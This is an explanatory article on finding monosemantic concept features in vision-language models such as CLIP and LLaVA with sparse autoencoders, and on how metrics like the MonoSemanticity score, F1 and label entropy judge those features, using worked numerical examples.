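# Monosemantic concept features in vision-language models: from dog breeds to symmetry

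## Vision-language models, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. CLIP and SigLIP match pictures with captions, while LLaVA writes answers to questions about pictures. All of these models turn a picture into long lists of numbers, called activations. The numbers are unlabeled, so none of them is marked "corgi" or "nineteenth century" in CLIP.

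Researchers try to break these activations into features, which are directions in activation space. A feature that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few features at a time. They have named features for concepts ranging from single dog breeds to symmetry. How far to trust these names depends partly on how the models process images, what an SAE does to the activations, and which images it is trained on.

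### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The researchers searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of much-searched articles, so the training data covers a huge range of things that have names.

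CLIP has two encoders. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every picture with every caption. N of these pairings are right and N² − N are wrong. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Training pushes the similarity up for right pairings and down for wrong ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ to caption $j$, the loss for picture $i$ is

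$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The same formula with the roles swapped scores each caption against all the pictures, and CLIP's loss averages the two. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, every step includes more than a billion wrong pairings.

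They had first tried to predict captions word by word. That model learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words a caption contained, but not their order. Switching from prediction to matching made training another four times more efficient.

The training task probably affects which features a model learns. A picture's vector has to contain whatever distinguishes its caption from 32,767 others, and the name of a breed does that well. Symmetry or the number of objects may be obvious in the pixels but seldom determine which caption is right. So one would expect CLIP to represent narrow, named categories more reliably than abstract properties, but this is a guess based on the loss function and needs to be checked against the activations.

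A trained CLIP model can also classify pictures without further training. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is to write a caption such as "A photo of a tabby cat" for each category and pick the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. This gives researchers an easy way to attach words to image vectors.

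### Patches, tokens and the class token

Most work on CLIP's features uses the versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which treats a picture much as a language model treats a sentence. The encoder cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. The version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 has 14-pixel patches, so a 336-by-336 image gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch holds 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a token. The encoder adds a learned position vector to each token because the order of the patches would otherwise be lost.

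An extra token, called the class token (often written CLS), goes at the front of the sequence. It belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every picture. All the tokens then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. By the last layer, the class token holds a summary of the whole picture. CLIP projects only this token into the space shared by images and captions.

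Researchers looking for features must choose which tokens to study. A feature of the class token describes the whole image, while a feature of the patch tokens can also show where something is in it. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, includes separate SAEs for the class token, the patch tokens and all tokens together.

### How LLaVA passes the picture on

LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this with a single learned matrix $\mathbf{W}$, which converts each of CLIP's grid tokens into a vector of the size that Vicuna uses for words:

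$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{Z}_v$$

Here $\mathbf{Z}_v$ stands for the tokens from CLIP and $\mathbf{H}_v$ for the converted ones. The converted tokens and the words of the user's question form one sequence, from which Vicuna generates its answer.

Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. CLIP's weights stayed frozen in both stages.

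*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the version used in many feature experiments. LLaVA-1.5 raises the resolution to 336 pixels and replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. According to the training details in *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, that network maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and takes its input from CLIP's next-to-last layer. This choice of layer makes sense because the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect CLIP's matching score, so CLIP's training didn't shape them directly.

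Because CLIP stays frozen, a researcher can find features in CLIP and then inspect or change the same features before they reach LLaVA's language model. But LLaVA uses CLIP's 576 patch tokens and not the class token, so an SAE for this purpose has to be trained on patch tokens.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the model's own units, and its activation is a single number. The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. Pach, Karthik and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and found neurons that fired for unrelated objects, including cellphones and rulers.

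The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* how this could work. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when most features are absent from most inputs, because two features that interfere then seldom occur together.

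They demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The angle between neighbours in a pentagon is 72 degrees, so a feature at full strength shows up in each neighbour at about 0.31, which is small enough for a simple threshold to remove.

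That experiment proves that superposition can happen, but not that it is why a neuron in CLIP fires for both cellphones and rulers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each feature separately, and they note that SAEs can find readable features where there is no superposition.

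Part of what Pach and colleagues saw also has a more mundane explanation. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so one could rotate all its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for places where the axes are special in this way. Pach and colleagues took their neurons from the residual stream and from CLIP's final projection, where there was little reason to expect each number to represent one concept.

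### What a sparse autoencoder does

Whatever the cause, the remedy is to look for better directions instead of reading the numbers one by one. An SAE learns a dictionary of $m$ features for activations of $d$ numbers, and the ratio $m/d$ is the expansion factor. The *Prisma* SAEs for the smaller ViT-B version of CLIP map 768 numbers to 49,152 features, a factor of 64.

The encoder comes first. It takes an activation $x$, subtracts a learned offset $b_d$, and computes one number for each feature:

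$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

$W_e$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and $b_e$ holds a learned threshold for each. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result $z$ is the list of feature activations, and training aims to make most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, which are the columns of $W_d$:

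$$\hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

The loss has two parts, the error of the reconstruction and a charge for using features:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second part, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Gradient descent (training by small adjustments) can't use the more direct penalty, a count of the active features, because the count does not change when an activation changes slightly.

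To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has three neurons and its SAE has five features. Both offsets are zero, and each feature's encoder row equals its direction. An image of a telephone next to a parrot produces the activation $x = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1)$.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder result | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| telephone | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| ruler | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.56 | 0 |
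| parrot | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| grass | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Two of the five features are active. The decoder computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1), which equals the original activation. The first neuron's value is 1.2 for this picture, and it would also be 1.2 for a ruler of strength 2, whose activation is (1.2, −1.6, 0). Someone looking at that neuron alone would find telephones and rulers mixed together, while the SAE has a separate feature for each.

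Reconstruction in this example fails when a telephone and a ruler appear together. If both have strength 2, the activation is (2.4, 0, 0). The encoder gives 1.44 for each, and the decoder returns (1.728, 0, 0), well short of the original. The scheme works only if features that interfere with each other rarely occur together.

### Four ways to keep the features few

The L1 penalty makes activations a little too small, a fault known as shrinkage. In the telephone and parrot example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the perfect reconstruction has no error and a penalty of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Lowering the two activations to 1.95 and 0.95 adds an error of 0.005 but cuts the penalty to 0.29, so the total falls to 0.295. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would also halve the penalty, without making the activations any sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing each direction's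 length at 1. Barez and colleagues report that the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline.

TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. This rule can be rigid. With $k = 1$, it would keep the telephone in the example and lose the parrot.

BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch, so a crowded scene can use more features than a plain one as long as the average stays at $k$. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a picture's features no longer depend on which other pictures are processed with it.

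Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction part of the loss. They train several nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own, so the smallest has to rely on general features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents this as a way to stop specialised features from replacing general ones, and *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP. The Matryoshka loss can be combined with any of the other rules, and Pach and colleagues use it with BatchTopK.

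No version of Pach and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE reconstructs CLIP's activations completely. With 20 features active on average, it explains 66.8% of the variation in the activations, leaving about a third that the features don't describe. With an average of one active feature it explains 31.3%, and with fifty, 74.9%. They chose 20 as a compromise, because stricter limits gave cleaner features but worse reconstructions.

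It isn't clear that a few dozen active features is the right order of magnitude for images. In the *Prisma* experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty had more than 500 active features per patch of CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token for the small language model GPT-2. When the number of active features was limited to 64 or 128, some features were still polysemantic. Joseph and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the higher count, including that a patch may hold more information than a word, but leave the question open.

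### The pictures behind the dictionary

An SAE learns only from the activations it is trained on, and for vision models these usually come from ImageNet images. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, which are skewed towards dogs. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), 118 of the categories are dog breeds, not counting wolves, foxes and wild dogs. This is partly because the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 categories with dog breeds for 2012, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). They also made sure that no category contains another, so ImageNet has many labels for breeds and none for "dog".

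The SAE never uses the labels, but the choice of categories still affects which features it learns. If the categories are of similar size, roughly one training picture in nine shows a pedigree dog. Because the loss is averaged over all training pictures, a feature that helps reconstruct beagles lowers it on thousands of pictures, whereas a feature for something that appears in ten pictures hardly lowers the average at all. A long list of breed features is therefore weak evidence that CLIP itself gives unusual weight to dogs. Similarly, CLIP may well represent a period of architecture even if an ImageNet dictionary has no feature for it.

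Researchers deliberately use this dependence. For their steering experiments, Joseph and colleagues trained general-purpose SAEs on ImageNet, then trained others on CelebA (celebrity faces) and Waterbirds (birds against land or water) to get features suited to those tasks. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained the same kind of TopK SAE on ImageNet and on Open Images, another large image collection. For CLIP with 32 active features, the average MonoSemanticity score, which measures how alike a feature's activating images are, was 0.498 on ImageNet and 0.416 on Open Images. Some of that gap may come from the test images, since each SAE was scored on images from its own collection.

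Such a score needs an independent measure of how similar two images are. Pach and colleagues use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. They use it only for this measurement, which keeps CLIP's own measure of similarity out of the score.

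## What it means for a feature to have one meaning

Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the images that activate it most. If the top 16 all show koalas, they call it a koala feature. But the name may not fit the rest of the dataset, where the feature could fire weakly on hundreds of images without koalas or fail to fire on most images with them.

The inference from "its top images all show koalas" to "this feature represents koalas" depends on five separate conditions:

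1. The top-activating images show koalas.
2. The images that activate the feature more weakly also show koalas.
3. The feature fires on most pictures of koalas.
4. The feature stays off for things that merely go with koalas, such as eucalyptus leaves.
5. The model uses the feature when it processes koalas.

A grid of top images is evidence for the first condition only.

### Where the inference can fail

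Weak activations can outnumber strong ones. Suppose a feature fires strongly on 40 of the 50 koalas in a set of 50,000 pictures, and a third as strongly on 400 pictures of sloths and grey teddy bears. Its top 16 images all show koalas, yet ten out of every eleven pictures that activate it show something else. Checking random pictures wouldn't help much, because most features don't activate on most inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a language-model feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so it couldn't test any explanation of the feature. Researchers therefore have to sample deliberately from the whole range of activations.

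Missed instances are harder to notice because they don't appear in a list of activating examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for them in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they had a second language model write ten texts similar to 15 that activate the feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad test texts don't seem to explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples. The true failure rate may be higher than 82 in 1,347, because the researchers first discarded nearly four-fifths of their sample, including rare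 features and features that didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

Eucalyptus is a different kind of problem, because the SAE's training can favour mixing it with koalas. Suppose the two always appear together, and that CLIP represents them by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Separate features for koalas and eucalyptus would have an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. It would also free one of the $k$ places in a TopK SAE. Nobody could discover the mixture without a picture of one alone, such as a koala on a vet's table or a eucalyptus with no koala in it.

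Even a perfect koala detector might have no effect on the model's output. Tian and colleagues point out that SAE features are approximations of the model, not components of it. Later layers could make no use of the direction that a feature describes. Pach and colleagues note that changing some features that detect a concept has no clear effect on the output.

### Precision, recall and F1

Labelled pictures make some of these conditions measurable. Let $A$ be the set of pictures on which a feature fires and $C$ the set of pictures that show the concept. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that show the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature fires:

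$$P = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The koala feature that also fires on sloths and teddy bears has a precision of 0.09 (40/440), a recall of 0.8 (40/50), and an F1 of 0.16. These scores depend on the activation threshold for firing, so an F1 score means little unless the threshold is also reported. If only activations above half the maximum count as firing, the sloths and teddy bears are excluded, so precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.89.

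Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to compare such measures. A "pets" neuron sees six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate names for it do as follows:

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
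| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

(Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the name as a prediction of the neuron's activation.)

Looking only at pictures that activate the neuron measures precision, and "pet" and "animal" tie on precision because making a name vaguer can never lower it. On recall alone, "dog" and "cat" would do as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two tests for measures of this kind. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random and the other adds extra labels. The score from a sound measure should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both tests, including F1. Judging a name by highly activating inputs alone failed at least one.

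If the threshold is low enough, stray weak activations and missed instances both lower the F1 score. The score can reveal confusion between koalas and eucalyptus only if some labelled pictures show one without the other. It does not measure whether the model uses the feature.

### Monosemantic, specific, nameable and important

The pets neuron fires on dogs and cats, so whether it has one meaning depends on whether "pet" is on the list of concepts. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Without such a limit, any combination, such as "cellphone or ruler", could count as a concept, and every neuron would be monosemantic. Choosing the list takes human judgement and is probably easier for animals than for styles of painting.

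A monosemantic feature needn't be specific. A feature for animals and a feature for corgis can each have one meaning, although some researchers use the MonoSemanticity score as a measure of specificity.

The meaning needn't have a name either. A feature might respond consistently to a texture or a camera angle that no common word describes. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared each feature from models of satellite imagery with 20 groups of categories from existing maps, such as water and cropland. In one of the models, 88% of the features matched at most one group, whereas the typical raw dimension matched 12. But most of that 88% matched no group at all. Such a feature could have a single meaning that these maps don't record, or no clear meaning, and the count can't distinguish the two.

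A feature's importance is separate from how clear its meaning is, and more important features may even have less clear meanings. In SAEs for language models, Zhang and Wang measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An average interpretability score that counts every feature equally hides this, because a handful of hard-to-interpret features hardly affects it.

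### How the MonoSemanticity score works

Labels exist for dog breeds but not for most things a feature might respond to. Pach and colleagues designed the MonoSemanticity score (MS) to work without labels. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature.

To calculate it, DINOv2 first turns each of $N$ images into a vector, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The feature's activations are then put on a scale from 0 to 1:

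$$\tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

The weight of a pair is the product $\tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m$, so a pair counts only if both images activate the feature. The score is the weighted average:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Take four images with activations of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. Pairs that include the fourth image have no weight, which leaves three:

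| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| first and third | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| second and third | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.98 | | 0.756 |

The score is 0.756/0.98, or about 0.77.

This is the formula in the version published at NeurIPS 2025. The formula in an earlier preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 0.13 in this example. Adding 96 images that don't activate the feature would cut that score to 0.00015, even though the feature had not changed. The code that Pach and colleagues released divides by the sum of the weights, according to Benson and colleagues.

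Now suppose that a feature responds to symmetry. It fires on a butterfly, a cathedral and a face with the same activations as before (1, 0.8 and 0.1), and each pair of these pictures has a similarity of 0.15. The MS is a weighted average of these similarities, so it is also 0.15. The feature has one meaning, but it scores low because the symmetrical things in the pictures don't look alike. A low MS is therefore evidence of several meanings only when instances of the concept resemble each other, as koalas do.

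A high MS does not mean that a feature detects every example of its concept. Images that don't activate the feature have no weight, so missing nine corgis out of ten doesn't lower a corgi feature's score. Weak activations do count, and enough of them can outweigh the strong ones. If two images have activation 1 and a hundred have activation 0.1, the pair of strong images contributes 1 to a total weight of 70.5. This makes MS a stricter test than a grid of top images, which leaves out weak activations.

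### Agreement with human judges

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of 1,000 questions showed the 16 top-activating images of one unit next to those of another, with the prompt "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The units were neurons from CLIP's last layer and features from SAEs trained on CLIP and SigLIP. Three of the 71 participants answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

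The majority picked the unit with the higher MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement was only 56.6%, not much better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. So MS can distinguish a clear feature from a muddled one, but it is unreliable for ranking two features with similar scores.

The study asked participants about similarity, which MS also measures, and showed them only top images. They couldn't have noticed a koala feature's weak activations on teddy bears. Most of them also wouldn't have found a grid of butterflies, cathedrals and faces "similar", whatever the feature responded to.

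*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compares MS with a measure based on words. A language model explains each feature from captions of image patches, and the score is how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from that explanation. A user study supported this measure too, but neither MS nor the other standard measures tested correlated with it. Apparently, a short description cannot always predict a feature's activations, even when the feature's images look alike.

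### Scores for neurons and SAE features

In the CLIP layers that Pach and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the highest MS of any raw neuron was 0.01. The best features of SAEs with the same width as the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86. For CLIP's last layer, about 90% of the features in a same-width SAE scored higher than the raw neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more units.

The averages are much lower than the best scores. Pach and colleagues give these figures for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer:

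| Expansion factor | Mean MS | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| no SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

The average score rises up to an expansion factor of 4 and then declines overall, eventually falling below that of the same-width SAE. The number of high-scoring features keeps growing, because the dictionary grows faster than their proportion falls. Someone looking for a clean feature for a particular concept may still prefer the largest dictionary, but a feature picked from it at random will probably be worse.

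The average MS peaks at 0.23, far below the 0.9 of the koala feature that Pach and colleagues show as an example. Some of the low-scoring features may represent abstract properties, like the symmetry feature above, and others may be plain mixtures, but MS can't distinguish the two.

### Why dense neurons score low and rare features can score high

Raw neurons score only 0.01 largely because of how the formula weights pairs of images. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so most pairs have no weight. A raw neuron has some value for every image, often negative, and after rescaling most of these values lie in the middle of the range. Nearly every pair then has a substantial weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset.

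For example, a neuron might have an activation of about 0.5 on nearly all of 50,000 images and 1 on the 50 koalas. Its top images would all be koalas, but the 1,225 pairs of koalas would have only about 0.0004% of the total weight, so its score would be almost the same as that of a neuron with no preference. If an SAE feature fired only on those 50 koalas, its score would equal the similarity among the koala images, perhaps 0.9.

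The published figures fit this explanation. Raw neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. If some were much cleaner than others and MS could detect it, we would expect more variation. Benson and colleagues confirmed the effect on satellite data, where a unit with the same activation everywhere would score 0.262 and the raw dimensions averaged 0.263 to 0.265. Components from principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two classical methods for finding better directions, also averaged 0.262 because they are dense too. Sparsity alone raises the score so much that SAEs with random feature directions achieve most of the increase that trained SAEs do.

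CLIP's neurons may well be polysemantic, as their mixed top images suggest. But the gap between the scores of 0.01 and 0.82 doesn't measure how far an SAE has separated their meanings. A fairer comparison would keep only each neuron's highest activations before scoring it.

The baseline also changes with the encoder that measures similarity. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the score for raw neurons rose from 0.01 to about 0.48, and the average SAE feature in the last layer scored between 0.54 and 0.62. An MS of 0.5 is therefore excellent with one encoder and mediocre with the other. The baseline may also differ between kinds of data. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports MS values of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language in one layer of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as evidence that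 single-concept features are harder to learn for images. That may be right, but the gap is hard to interpret without the average similarity of random pairs in each case.

Very rare features have the opposite problem. If a feature fires on only two images, its MS is the similarity of those two, and near-duplicate photographs will give it a score close to 1. This probably explains the perfect scores at an expansion factor of 64, which appeared in every layer that Pach and colleagues tested. The lowest scores in the table also suggest rare features. A score of −0.12 means that the images that activate the feature are less alike than random ones, which can easily happen by chance with two or three images but is unlikely with hundreds. Benson and colleagues leave out features active on fewer than 20 samples, which makes the highest scores more meaningful.

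### Latent activation coherence

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a score that needs no outside encoder. It compares the sets of features that images activate. A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above its own average on the training images. If two images have the sets of active features $B_1$ and $B_2$, their similarity is

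$$\frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

that is, the number of features they share divided by the number that either of them activates. A feature's score is the average of this similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active. Filus and Pokuciński call it the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), after a psychologist's theory of similarity.

For example, suppose a wing feature is active on two photographs of birds. The first photograph also activates features for beaks, feathers and sky, and the second activates those for beaks, feathers and branches. Counting the wing feature, the photographs share three features out of five, a similarity of 0.6. If the wing feature also fires on a photograph of an aeroplane, along with features for engines and runways, that photograph shares one feature out of six with each bird photograph. The average similarity over the three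 pairs falls to 0.31.

The motivation was that MS depends on the encoder. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in the vision-language model BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and MS values follow the same order. TMS and MS agree fairly well for SAEs trained on DINOv3, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 across features. For SAEs trained on CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. In some cases where the two scores disagree, TMS is clearly closer to a person's judgment. For example, one DINOv3 feature that fired on a mix of animals, textures, boats and food had an MS of about 0.3 but a TMS of only 0.05.

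Filus and Pokuciński then tested whether a high score goes with features that can be removed cleanly. They trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models. For each SAE, they also trained a linear probe to recognise 100 ImageNet categories from the feature activations. For a given category, they set the features with the largest probe weights to zero and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that category dropped. If one feature contains most of the information about a category, deleting it should cause a large drop.

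SAEs with higher average scores showed larger drops. For CLIP, with four features deleted, the correlation between score and drop was 0.86 for TMS and 0.65 for MS. With 16 or more deleted, neither correlation was statistically significant. MS did better than TMS on DINOv3 at every number of deletions, and on BLIP2 when eight or fewer features were deleted. So TMS's advantage is mostly confined to CLIP, where the encoder distorts MS most.

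The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a high-scoring feature is easier to delete than a low-scoring one in the same dictionary. Sparsity may also explain part of the correlations, since SAEs with fewer active features tend to have higher scores and to represent each category with fewer features. Finally, the drop in accuracy was measured on the probe, and CLIP might not use the deleted features.

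TMS also replaces one dependence with another, because a feature's score now depends on the rest of the dictionary. Features that always occur with the same other features score higher. A koala feature that also responds to eucalyptus would score high, because its images share many other features. The symmetry feature would again score low, since a butterfly, a cathedral and a face have few other features in common.

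## Features for specific categories such as dog breeds

A feature that fires on pictures of Border Terriers might track the breed, or it might track the rough, often tan coat, the broad head, a typical pose, or the lawn that appears in many photographs of dogs. To count as a feature for the breed, it has to fire on Border Terriers whatever their pose, colour and surroundings, and stay off for other dogs with the same coat or on the same lawn. The same test applies to other fine-grained categories, such as bird species and car models, which differ from their closest alternatives only in details.

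Researchers have found features for visual details of dogs and for image backgrounds. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes one feature for dogs' noses and another for dogs with black, white and brown coats, both from an SAE trained on CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the prompt for naming features gives "white and brown dogs" as a sample answer. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* shows a feature for dogs with their tongues out. Joseph and colleagues found that their Waterbirds SAE learned features for land and water backgrounds.

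A coat feature is easy to mistake for a breed feature. ImageNet has four Swiss breeds with black, white and brown coats, including the Bernese Mountain Dog. If 14 of the top 16 images for a feature for this coat pattern happened to show Bernese Mountain Dogs, most people would name the feature after the breed.

### The Border Terrier feature in an early CLIP dictionary

Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs for CLIP in 2024, using the class token's activations on ImageNet pictures at a late layer of the ViT-L version. The dictionary had 65,536 features, 64 times the width of the layer. About 26 were active on an average picture, and together they explained 86% of the variation in the activations. Most features fired rarely, weakly and apparently at random. The rest included features for Border Terriers, time periods and places.

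Because the top images might share something other than the breed, Fry checked a few features with feature visualisation, which generates a synthetic picture that strongly activates a feature. For a tennis feature, the synthetic picture contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of the men's professional tour. Fry made similar pictures for the Border Terrier feature and showed them next to its nine top images.

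Feature visualisation can show that an apparent dog-breed feature actually responds to the lawn. It is less useful for checking whether a feature distinguishes similar breeds, because it shows what activates the feature most but not what else activates it almost as strongly. For example, a synthetic image of a terrier would look much the same whether the feature activated on half of all Norwich Terriers or on none.

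However, Fry also reported that dog features had much higher label entropy than features for other things, because their top images mixed many breeds. Fry took this as a sign that the SAE's features did not separate the breeds well. The Border Terrier feature may therefore have been an unusually clean example.

### Label entropy

Label entropy measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over the labels of a dataset. Lim and colleagues, who credit the measure to Fry, calculate it from each feature's top images. If $a_c$ is the feature's total activation on the images with label $c$, that label's share is

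$$p_c = \frac{a_c}{\sum_{k} a_{k}}$$

and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. A feature whose images all show one breed has an entropy of 0 bits, and one split equally among eight breeds has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A feature with three quarters of its activation on Border Terriers and one quarter on Norwich Terriers has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is 1, 8 and about 1.75 in these three cases.

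In the SAE of Lim and colleagues, interpretable features with low entropy tended to represent specific categories, while those with high entropy represented things like a shared visual style. Jacquier and colleagues use a related measure, class purity, to score features on ImageNet. They don't calculate it on Open Images, whose pictures don't each have a single label.

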